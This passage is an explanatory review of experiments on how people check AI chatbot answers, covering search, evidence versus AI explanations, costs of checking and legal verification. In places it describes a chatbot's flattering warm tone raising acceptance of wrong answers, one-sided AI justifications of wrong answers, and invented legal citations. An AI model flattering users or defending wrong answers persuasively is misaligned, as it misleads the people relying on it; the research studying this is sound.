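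Checking could also look useless because sensible people check the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose somebody gets 80 easy answers from a chatbot, of which 5% are wrong, and 20 hard ones, of which 40% are wrong. They check only the hard answers and correct half of the errors in them. Afterwards, 20% of the checked answers are still wrong, compared with 5% of the unchecked ones. Somebody who saw only those two figures might conclude that checking does harm, even though it removed four of the 12 errors.

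To separate the effect of checking from the reasons people check, researchers have to randomly choose who gets help checking and then grade everyone's answers.

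## Experiments: what helps people catch a wrong AI answer

To test a way of checking AI answers, researchers can plant errors in the answers and count how many wrong ones people accept. Accepting a wrong AI answer is called *overreliance*. Someone who rejected every answer would never overrely on AI, so the better experiments also count how many correct answers people accept.

### Searching the web

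In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Everyone saw three right answers and three wrong ones. For example, some participants read, correctly, that bottlenose dolphins were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, while others read that Asian elephants were. Participants could ask the chatbot further questions, click a button for Google results or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

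Easy access to search did not prevent overreliance. Participants' odds of giving a right final answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot's answer was right. Whether people searched depended mostly on the person. For all six questions, 82 participants opened ordinary web pages, while 63 never opened any. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary pages they opened.

Participants who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summaries, were more accurate on average, but those who opened more ordinary web pages were not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with other AI tools could be an alternative to web search, but their results give reasons for caution. Participants did no better on questions for which they opened more AI sources than usual, and the link between AI sources and accuracy was significant only when the chatbot was right. Consulting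 a second AI seems to have helped people trust correct answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones, as one would expect if models share errors.

The questions also put ordinary search at a disadvantage. The researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant diversity. The researchers counted Colombia as correct, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. A participant who doubted that answer could find a Wikipedia list that supported it. The researchers had first planned to use questions that earlier chatbots got wrong, but newer models answered most of those correctly. Chatbots that search the web may now mainly make errors that also turn up in a quick search.

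In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 Americans rate nine AI answers to general questions on subjects such as health and law. Three answers were correct, three had minor errors and three had major ones. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to run a Google search for each question and upload a screenshot of it. Their search box contained a suggested query, which they could change.

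| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied with the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participants' own searches | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Ratings of wrong answers fell by similar amounts whether people were given search results or searched for themselves, but ratings of correct answers rose only when people searched for themselves. The gap in ratings between correct answers and those with major errors was 0.97 points without search results, 1.34 with supplied results and 1.53 with people's own searches. Minor errors remained hard to spot, and even people with search results rated answers containing them about 3.4 out of 5, above the midpoint.

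The supplied results were no worse than the ones people found themselves, since about 91% of each contained a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people distrust evidence an AI provides for its own answer. A simpler explanation may be that people who searched could open the pages, while the others saw only screenshots.

Because the researchers decided who searched, this is good evidence that searching helps when the top results contain the right answer. Searching can do harm when they don't. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on news in which searching made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

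### Documents, passages and explanations

A chatbot can also show people something to check its answer against, so they don't have to search for it themselves. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three such aids in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. Their 162 participants, all in the United States, each judged 15 AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study of a rare grouse in Alberta, Canada.

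One group of 54 could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and the third saw an AI explanation of the answer. The second and third groups could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
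| Answers accepted (about 70% were correct) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

Both shortcuts saved time, and the differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But people with explanations missed far more of the wrong answers, and that difference was clearly significant.

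The last two rows of the table are calculated from the ones above. The share of right judgements is correct answers accepted plus wrong answers caught. The share of answers accepted is correct answers accepted plus wrong answers missed. Subtracting the second share from the first gives wrong answers caught minus wrong answers missed, which for the explanation group is 80.8 − 86.5 = −5.7. Since 30 of every 100 answers were wrong, this difference means that people in the group caught about 12 and missed about 18.

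This did not show in overall accuracy because most of the answers were correct, and the explanation group accepted nearly all of those. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in an experiment where the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. With a richer display of the advice, people followed 77.4% of the correct advice, up from 67.8% with a plainer one, so their responses improved on average. But they overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%.

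The CSIRO participants had little warning that anything was wrong. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, and the explanation group trusted the AI that had written the answers the most. The researchers may have encouraged this trust by telling participants in the instructions that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had prompted a model to justify the answer, although its explanations sometimes included objections to a wrong answer anyway. The experiment therefore tested one-sided explanations that people believed were independent checks. A user who asks a chatbot why its answer is right may get an equally one-sided explanation.

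Passages can also leave out information needed to check an answer. Three paragraphs may show where a study took place but omit half of its recommendations. When an answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They also scored higher than people with passages, although that difference could be due to chance.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found the same advantage for evidence. Participants checked single sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten groups of participants saw different parts of this work. On the sentences where the assistant was least confident, seeing search results and quotations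 helped people when the assistant was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. Seeing its reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores led to overreliance.

Explanations did no such harm in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The 208 participants judged eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI labelled each claim true or false and stated how certain it was, but half of its labels were wrong. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen, then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

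| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Warren and colleagues think the explanations did no harm because they quoted the evidence, so people could compare the explanation with it. One participant wrote that the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic.

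About 64% of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that provided links to outside websites, between 10% and 28% of people clicked them. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably helped, as did the task, which was to decide whether the AI could be trusted. Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. Those without an explanation did so 83% of the time on average, compared with 55–57% for those with one.

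All three groups had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. Participants who rejected a wrong verdict had not necessarily found the truth, because "do more research" was a safe choice for anyone in doubt. The researchers also removed the sources' names and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to work out the sources, and some took statistics as a sign of quality.

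Knowing the subject offers limited protection against a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with a general group of online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a label and it was wrong, the tutors followed it 66% of the time and the others 75.5%. When the AI also gave written reasoning, the tutors no longer had a significant advantage.

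It may help to think about the question before looking at the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the suggestion was right and 61% when it was wrong. People who worked on smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same sign of overreliance. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which overreliance fell when people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice. Someone who has already read the answer can't decide first, but they can look up a claim without first asking the chatbot to defend it.

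### Friendly chatbots and verification buttons

Yazan and colleagues also varied their chatbot's tone while keeping the content the same. Some participants got a neutral version, and others got a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When the answer was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. Only seven people mentioned its friendliness when explaining how they decided what to trust, and four of them disliked it. Participants' accuracy was not significantly lower with the warm chatbot, so the effect on agreement may be smaller than it looks.

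In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar found a similar effect with health misinformation, which people judged more credible when an AI health assistant was more conversational. Each of the 477 participants asked the assistant one question and got a false answer, in a style that was more conversational for some participants than for others. One false answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

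The researchers also tested ways to counter this. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and for a third group the button was optional. A comparison group had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

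These results suggest that doing a check helps more than reading a warning to check. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, varied several features of AI search answers at once and found that cues to verify did not make people more likely to check the answers. Highly credible sources made people less likely to check, which fits the case of the interviewee who trusted an answer because it cited CNN.

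However, every answer in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as a success. A button that made people doubt everything would have done just as well. The people who clicked the optional button may also have been more suspicious to begin with.

### AI as the checker

Another option is to have an AI do the check. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people saw no fact checks, some saw fact checks written by humans, some saw ChatGPT's, and some could click to see ChatGPT's. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

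The human fact checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. ChatGPT's fact checks did not improve discernment. ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it gave people little reason to believe the true ones, because it endorsed only three of the 20, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by almost 13 points.

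The model was ChatGPT 3.5, so its error rate is out of date. A newer AI checker can be more accurate than most people. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI assistant's verdicts were right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Individuals averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote among several people reached 80.6%.

But people could still improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues ran their AI up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. When no more than 62% agreed, they gave the sentence to people. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers for these sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's evidence, without its verdict or reasoning, accuracy rose to 91.3%. The gains look small because the AI alone handled 85% of the sentences.

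### When the help is taken away

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who check news with an AI become better at doing it alone. Over four weeks, 67 participants took part in three sessions. In each, they judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged four new ones without help. The chatbot could search Google, and the researchers had instructed it to persuade people who were wrong.

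With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points within a session. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in week zero. Nearly all the decline came from people increasingly accepting fake news as real.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* says that unaided performance fell by 15 points from before the study started, but the 15.3-point drop is between people's scores just after using the chatbot in week zero and at the same point in week four. At the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in week four than in week zero, which could be due to chance. The clearer result is that people did worse right after the AI had helped them, increasingly so over the month. They may have stopped scrutinising the items once they were used to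 having help, or grown tired of the task.

No group did the same sessions without AI, so the study can't rule out boredom or harder items in later weeks. Rani and colleagues also lost more than a third of their initial 105 participants. Still, there is little sign that a month of talking to a persuasive chatbot taught people to spot fakes, though about a quarter of the participants came to feel that the AI was teaching them.

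The 21-point gain measures how much a reliable checker helps. The researchers had removed in advance the items that the AI misjudged, so agreeing with the chatbot was nearly always right. When the checker is wrong, people would need the skills they failed to learn.

People tended to do worse during conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions, but better on fake items afterwards. Danry told MIT News that an AI that asks questions is better for learning than one that gives answers. This is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to get guiding questions, and they compared many features of the conversations, so some of the links could be coincidences.

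Jain and colleagues found that people checking Gemini's sentences got better over time, until seeing the AI's evidence no longer helped them. By then, the AI's more directive help made them less accurate. Aids that help beginners may therefore hinder more experienced people.

### When evidence beats explanation

An aid helps people find errors only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. If an AI answers "Alberta" when the source article is about Scottish grouse, paragraphs from the article won't mention Alberta. But a model asked to justify its answer can often write a plausible paragraph for either place.

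In the CSIRO data, about 70% of the answers were correct before anyone checked them. Among the answers people accepted, about 79% were correct when they had read an explanation, 91% when they had read passages, and 89% when they had read the full article. Explanations therefore gave people some information, but they raised the share of correct answers less than half as much as passages did.

This also helps explain Warren and colleagues' result. Explanations are most dangerous when they replace the evidence, but these pointed to particular sentences in documents that people could open, so people could spot a bad explanation by checking the source.

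Evidence loses its advantage if the passages omit what matters or if the top search results repeat the error. The advantage also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only 5% of the CSIRO answers had been wrong and people had behaved in the same way, the explanation group would have had the best overall accuracy, at about 95%, compared with 90% for the full article and 84% for passages. But people could also have scored 95% by accepting every answer. When errors are rare, the share of errors caught is therefore a better measure of a check than overall accuracy.

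Asking for arguments on both sides is a possible compromise. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested explanations that argue for and against a claim. According to Jain and colleagues, such explanations reduce overreliance but make people reject more correct answers. Caulfield's follow-up question, which asks for the evidence for and against, may carry the same risk if readers read only the AI's summary and not the sources.

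### Why better checkers may not owe it to their method

Comparing people who chose a check with people who didn't can be misleading, as an experiment with headlines by DeVerna and colleagues shows. Participants who could click to see ChatGPT's verdict were 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline if they clicked than if they didn't, even though the verdict correctly said the headline was false. DeVerna and colleagues warn that this comparison does not show cause and effect. When they showed the same verdicts to people who had no choice, belief in those headlines did not rise significantly. It is more likely that people clicked on headlines they already found believable, or that more trusting people clicked more often, than that the verdicts made people believe the headlines.

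The advice to consult a second AI has the same problem. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who used more AI sources were more accurate, but they may also have been more careful or better at judging what they read. That would explain why people were no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI sources than they usually did.

People may save a second AI or a web search for the hardest questions, as they may with other kinds of checking. That would hide any benefit, so this comparison doesn't prove that either one is useless.

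Nahar and colleagues avoided this problem for web search by randomly choosing who had to search. A similar experiment could give everyone the same answers to judge and randomly assign some people to ask a second AI, others to search the web and others to do neither. The answers would need to include both errors that the second AI also makes and errors that it doesn't, because researchers could learn little about one kind from results on the other.

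## Cost: how long checking takes and when it pays

Checking an AI answer can take anything from seconds to days. The times below come from very different settings, so they show only the rough scale and can't be compared directly.

| Check | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a website's parent organisation | 51 seconds, for fact-checkers | A first look at who is behind the site, with no verdict on its claims |
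| Judging a short AI answer against an article | 46 seconds | Reading and deciding, with the right article already supplied |
| Tracing a cited fact to its source | About 2 minutes | Illingworth's own estimate, for a source that is easy to open |
| Reviewing and cleaning up AI-written code | About 11 minutes of a two-hour task | The programmer's own review, without testing or a colleague's review |
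| Reviewing a finished piece of professional work | 109 minutes | An expert's assessment, without any corrections |
| Fact-checking a political claim for publication | Hours to days | Research, interviews, waiting for replies and writing up |

The last row gives a rough range, since an average would not mean much. A fact-checker may spend ten minutes finding the right statistic and then wait a day for a politician's office to reply. Many claims also mix truth and falsehood. Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) point out in *CO-FACTCHECKER* that fact-checkers must choose between close verdicts, such as "mixture" and "mostly false" on Snopes, and then convince readers that they chose correctly.

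The 109 minutes of review time come from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from professional jobs. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses GDPval's figures to calculate how much time AI can save if an expert reviews every draft. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves, while GPT-5 wrote a draft in about 4.5. Drafting and review together take 113.5 minutes, so the work can be at most 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI had announced that AI could do these tasks roughly 100 times as fast, but that counted only the model's time. Even a perfect model that wrote instantly would make the work only 3.7 times as fast unless review also got faster.

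The imbalance is larger still when AI does both the writing and the checking. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-generated misinformation, the cheapest models wrote an article for about a tenth of a cent. Fact-checking one with an AI agent cost more than 20 cents, and web searches usually accounted for most of that.

Writers can reduce the time their readers spend checking. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that an author sets out an argument once, but each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If 50 readers each spend two minutes looking for the passage behind a claim, they spend 100 minutes in total, whereas the author could have quoted the passage in two minutes.

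### Reviewing AI-written code

Some of the best measurements come from programming. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). For each task, the researchers randomly assigned whether the programmer could use AI.

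Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

The 9% leaves out testing and debugging, which Becker and colleagues counted separately. The total times include the time programmers spent making changes after a colleague reviewed their work, but not the colleague's time.

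Checking explains only part of the slowdown, since writing prompts, waiting for the AI and sitting idle also took time. If tasks took 19% longer with AI and reviewing made up 9% of the total time, they would still have taken about 8% longer with no reviewing. This estimate is rough because the 9% comes from a subset of screen recordings.

A second study began in August 2025 with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both groups may still have been slower with AI, because the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

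METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the true time savings are probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also worked on other things while an AI agent wrote code, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken them.

Asking people how much AI helps them is no substitute for measuring it. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from a 1.3-fold gain a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly the programmers in the first study had misjudged their speed.

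### How often leading models are wrong

Whether a check is worth the time depends partly on how often the AI makes mistakes. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting unsupported statements, runs a leaderboard that tests models on summarising documents. Hobbs and Hinson report its results for 22 October 2026, when the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. Some older models had lower rates. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 7.0%, compared with 12.1% for the newer Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

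Vectara calculates these rates by giving each model more than 7,700 articles and counting the share of its summaries that an automatic detector flags. A summary with one unsupported detail therefore counts the same as a summary with five.

Suppose each summary contains ten claims and errors occur independently. A rate of 12.1% per summary then means that only about 1.3% of claims are wrong:

1 − (1 − 0.0128)^10 ≈ 0.121

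But the chance of an error grows with the number of claims. At the same rate per claim, a report with 40 claims would have a 40% chance of containing at least one error.

The leaderboard also measures only whether a summary is faithful to its document. It doesn't penalize a model for repeating a mistake from the document, and it doesn't test answers that a model gives from memory or a web search. The detector can be wrong too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Vectara's own researchers Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes limitations in current detectors.

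Error rates on other tasks can be very different. Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5 draft 140 short briefs, each with nine figures from companies' financial filings, and found no mistakes. But copying figures from a filing is a narrow task. In legal research, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in the rate of false citations across eight generations of ChatGPT. Readers therefore need an error rate for their own task, because a model's general ranking may be a poor guide to it.

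### When a check pays

A simple rule compares what a check is likely to save with what it costs. The check pays when:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss if it gets through > cost of the check

Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would catch the error 80% of the time, and a missed error would cause ten hours of rework. The check saves an average of 24 minutes (0.05 × 0.8 × 600), so it is worth doing if it takes less time than that. If the error would cause only half an hour of rework, the same check saves an average of 1.2 minutes, which may be less time than it takes to open the source.

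Catching an error early saves only the extra time it would take if found late. If an error would take ten minutes to fix now and 600 minutes if found later, catching it now saves 590 minutes.

Lijo uses a model from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, to work out how long readers should keep looking for errors. Suppose an error, if there is one, takes five minutes to find on average, and every minute of looking has the same chance of success. The first minute then finds an existing error about one time in five. If finding it saves 590 minutes, the first minute of checking saves, on average, 118 minutes multiplied by the chance that there is an error. This is more than the minute spent checking when the chance of an error is above 1 in 118, or about 0.85%.

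Checking isn't worth starting if the draft's chance of error is below 0.85%. Above that, it is worth continuing until the chance that an error gets through has fallen to 0.85%. For a draft with a 5% chance of error, that takes about nine minutes and catches 83% of errors. It takes about 12 minutes if the chance is 10%, and less than one minute if it is 1%.

In the model, a better AI saves the reader time without making the finished work more accurate, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including that a draft has at most one important error. Lijo found that it holds only approximately if readers stop at the first error they find. Nobody has yet tested it on people.

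Lijo tested a related prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked draft briefs for planted errors. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. When 30% of the drafts were wrong and the reviewer was told so, no errors got through. When it was falsely told that only 3% were wrong, it made far fewer lookups, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the instructions, the false error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in missed errors.

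Lawyers don't know the true error rate either. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows them to check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers can't apply this guidance properly, because nobody has the necessary evidence on how often each tool fails at each legal task, how serious the failures are and how easy they are to notice. A lawyer who has found a tool reliable for summarising short documents still doesn't know how well it drafts arguments from long ones.

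Lawyers could test a tool themselves, but they would need many examples. If they check a number of drafts and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the tool's error rate is below roughly 3 divided by that number. They would need about 67 error-free drafts to show that the rate is below 4.5%, and about 350 to show that it is below 0.85%. Lijo's 140 clean briefs show, with the same confidence, that Haiku's error rate on that task is below 2.1%.

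The rule also works best when the person deciding whether to check bears the loss. If a client or a court bears it, skipping the check can seem worthwhile. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because the penalties for not checking outweigh the effort of checking. Invented cases still reach courts, which suggests that penalties lead only some lawyers to check.

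### Checking some of the claims

Readers who can't check every claim can check a sample. Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, four of them wrong, and a reader checks ten at random. All four errors escape if they are among the 30 unchecked claims. The first has a 30 in 40 chance of being there. If it is, 29 unchecked places remain among the other 39 claims, and so on:

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

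The reader therefore finds nothing wrong about 30% of the time. If each check catches a false claim only 80% of the time, the figure rises to about 40%. Even a reader who catches every false claim they check finds only one of the four errors on average. That may be enough to reject the answer, but correcting it requires finding all four.

Checking the claims that look most doubtful can work much better than checking claims at random. If three of the four errors are among the ten most doubtful-looking claims, a reader who checks those ten finds three errors instead of one. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer with a single lookup found the planted error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice.

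Software can help choose which claims a person should check. Hobbs and Hinson tested two fast automated checkers that each caught about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 11% of supported ones. If such a checker read 1,000 claims, 13 of them wrong, it would flag about 117, including about nine of the wrong ones. A person who checked 117 claims at random would find only one or two errors. These accuracy figures come from tests in which the checker had the source document, so they may not hold for open questions.

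A reader should check a medicine's dose before checking its approval date, even if the date is more likely to be wrong, because the dose has the higher expected loss (the chance of error multiplied by the time an error would lose). If the dose has a 2% chance of being wrong and an error would lose ten hours, the expected loss is 12 minutes. If the date has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would lose five minutes, the expected loss is half a minute.

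Random checks still have an advantage when the reader is bad at judging which claims are risky. If all four errors are in sentences that look harmless, checking the ten most doubtful claims finds none of them. A reader could check seven risky claims and three random ones, which is slightly less efficient but gives some chance of catching errors the reader wouldn't suspect.

### What a clean sample proves

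A reader who finds no errors in a sample needs to know how far to trust the rest. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses the term *predictive value of pass* for the chance that a text is free of errors, given that it passed a partial check.

The calculation needs a starting estimate of how many texts are reliable. Take 100 answers with 40 claims each, and suppose half of the answers contain no errors and half contain four. The reader checks ten random claims in each. All 50 reliable answers pass, and so do 30% of the others, which is 15. Of the 65 that pass, 50 are reliable, or 77%. The sample has raised the reader's confidence from 50% to 77%, which is useful but well short of certainty. In general:

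predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Here *p* is the share of texts that are reliable, and *q* is the chance that an unreliable one passes.

A clean sample is less convincing in a longer text if the number of errors stays the same. Bańka and Chudziak consider texts that contain either no errors or two, with both kinds equally common. If a text has ten claims and the reader checks five without finding an error, the chance that the whole text is error-free is 82%. With 80 claims and the same five checks, the chance is 53%, barely above the 50% the reader started with. To be at least 80% sure, the reader has to check five claims out of ten but 40 out of 80. To be at least 90% sure, the reader has to check seven out of ten or 53 out of 80.

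Padding an answer with true statements therefore makes it more likely to pass a check, but makes the pass weaker evidence that the answer is reliable. The effect is much smaller if the number of errors grows with length. When 20% of the claims in an unreliable text were false, the predictive value of a pass fell only from 82% to 76% as the text grew from ten claims to 80.

Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the formula on texts they had assembled from claims already labelled true or false. The match is unsurprising, because these texts met the formula's assumptions that the reader picks claims at random and never misjudges one. They did not test real AI answers, in which errors may cluster and some claims matter more than others. Their advice to check more claims in a longer answer, or to ask for a shorter one, is still sound.

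### When errors are rare

Checking can save time even when errors are rare, but it can start to feel pointless as AI improves. Suppose 1% of claims are wrong, and each check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. A reader will spend about 250 minutes checking, on average, for every error caught. If an uncaught error would waste ten hours, checking still saves time overall. But about two out of three readers who check 50 claims will find no errors, and many of them will probably stop checking.

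Fifty checks that find no errors are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%, even if the reader never misses an error. People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. The 80% in the example may therefore be too high for someone who hasn't seen a mistake in weeks.

Experience is a poor guide to when checking is worthwhile, because checking takes a little time every day but only occasionally saves a lot. It makes more sense to decide in advance which claims are always worth checking, such as doses and quotations for publication, and to keep a record of what the checks find.

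### Does checking cancel the time saved?

In some work, a full check may take up all the time that AI saved. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) makes this argument about legal practice. AI models don't understand whether a statement is true, and users can't see how the models arrived at it. Lawyers must vouch for everything they submit, so they have to verify all of it. Yuvaraj, quoted in Above the Law, measures a tool's net value as the time and money it saves minus the cost of verifying its output for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

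In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj (2025) hypothesizes that this net value will often be negligible. Yuvaraj reasons that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on a Canadian legal website, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long these tasks take lawyers. It argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. It also says that lawyers should not use general-purpose chatbots for legal research.

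A commenter on Slaw defended Yuvaraj, arguing that invented cases create a new kind of work because a lawyer may search for a long time before concluding that a case doesn't exist. The commenter added that lawyers also have to look for what the AI has left out.

Leigh Vickery of the legal services company Level Legal writes in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) that checking takes little time for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work.

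In a randomised trial reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students did six legal tasks with the specialised tool Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model or without AI. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Work done with Vincent contained about as much invented material as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced some.

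These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI rarely saves lawyers anything. But the students weren't submitting their work to a court, so they had less reason to check it as thoroughly as Yuvaraj thinks a practising lawyer must.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends largely on whether it is quicker than doing the work. Lijo imagines an analyst who needs 90 minutes to write a brief by hand but 34 minutes to check an AI draft against the original filings and correct it, a saving of 56 minutes. Confirming that cited cases exist is also relatively quick, since a lawyer can look up each one.

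Omissions are different because, as Williams points out, nothing in a draft shows which important precedent is missing, so a lawyer can be sure of finding it only by redoing the research. For that part of the job, Yuvaraj is probably right that a full check leaves little or no saving. Where lawyers must verify everything, a better model doesn't shorten the check much either. Drafting time can fall almost to zero, but they still have to read the sources.

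So far, automated checkers can do only part of that reading. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, the best system scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. All the systems had the most trouble detecting when a brief misrepresented the content of a real case, which a lawyer can usually do only by reading the case.

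## Where checking fails: new claims, specialist questions and original results

Looking up a claim works only if someone reliable has written about it and the reader can understand what they wrote. When a claim is very new, there may be no reliable source. On a specialist question, a reliable source may exist, but the reader may not understand it. And when an AI produces an original result, such as a new proof, nobody else has written about it yet.

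### Searching before reliable pages exist

A *data void* is a search topic that few or no reliable pages cover yet. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in May 2018, and *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes how manipulators exploit such gaps. Most voids do no harm until something, such as breaking news or a reporter's use of an unfamiliar term, makes many people search for the same phrase at once. Manipulators may then fill the gap with conspiracy theories before anyone has written a careful account.

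In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested how searching online affects belief in news stories. In five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021, Americans judged popular articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets, usually within two or three days of publication. Published fact-checks were unlikely to exist that early, so the researchers had professional fact-checkers rate the same articles and used their most common verdict as the correct one.

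In the first and last experiments, the researchers randomly chose who was required or encouraged to search. In the other three, people judged an article, then searched and judged it again. The third experiment took place several months after the second and used the same articles. The fourth used only articles about COVID-19.

| Experiment | Comparison | Time since publication | Change in belief in false stories (points) | Change in belief in true stories (points) |
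|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | Up to 48 hours | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Before and after searching | Up to 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3 | Before and after searching | 3 to 6 months | +6.6 | +4.7 |
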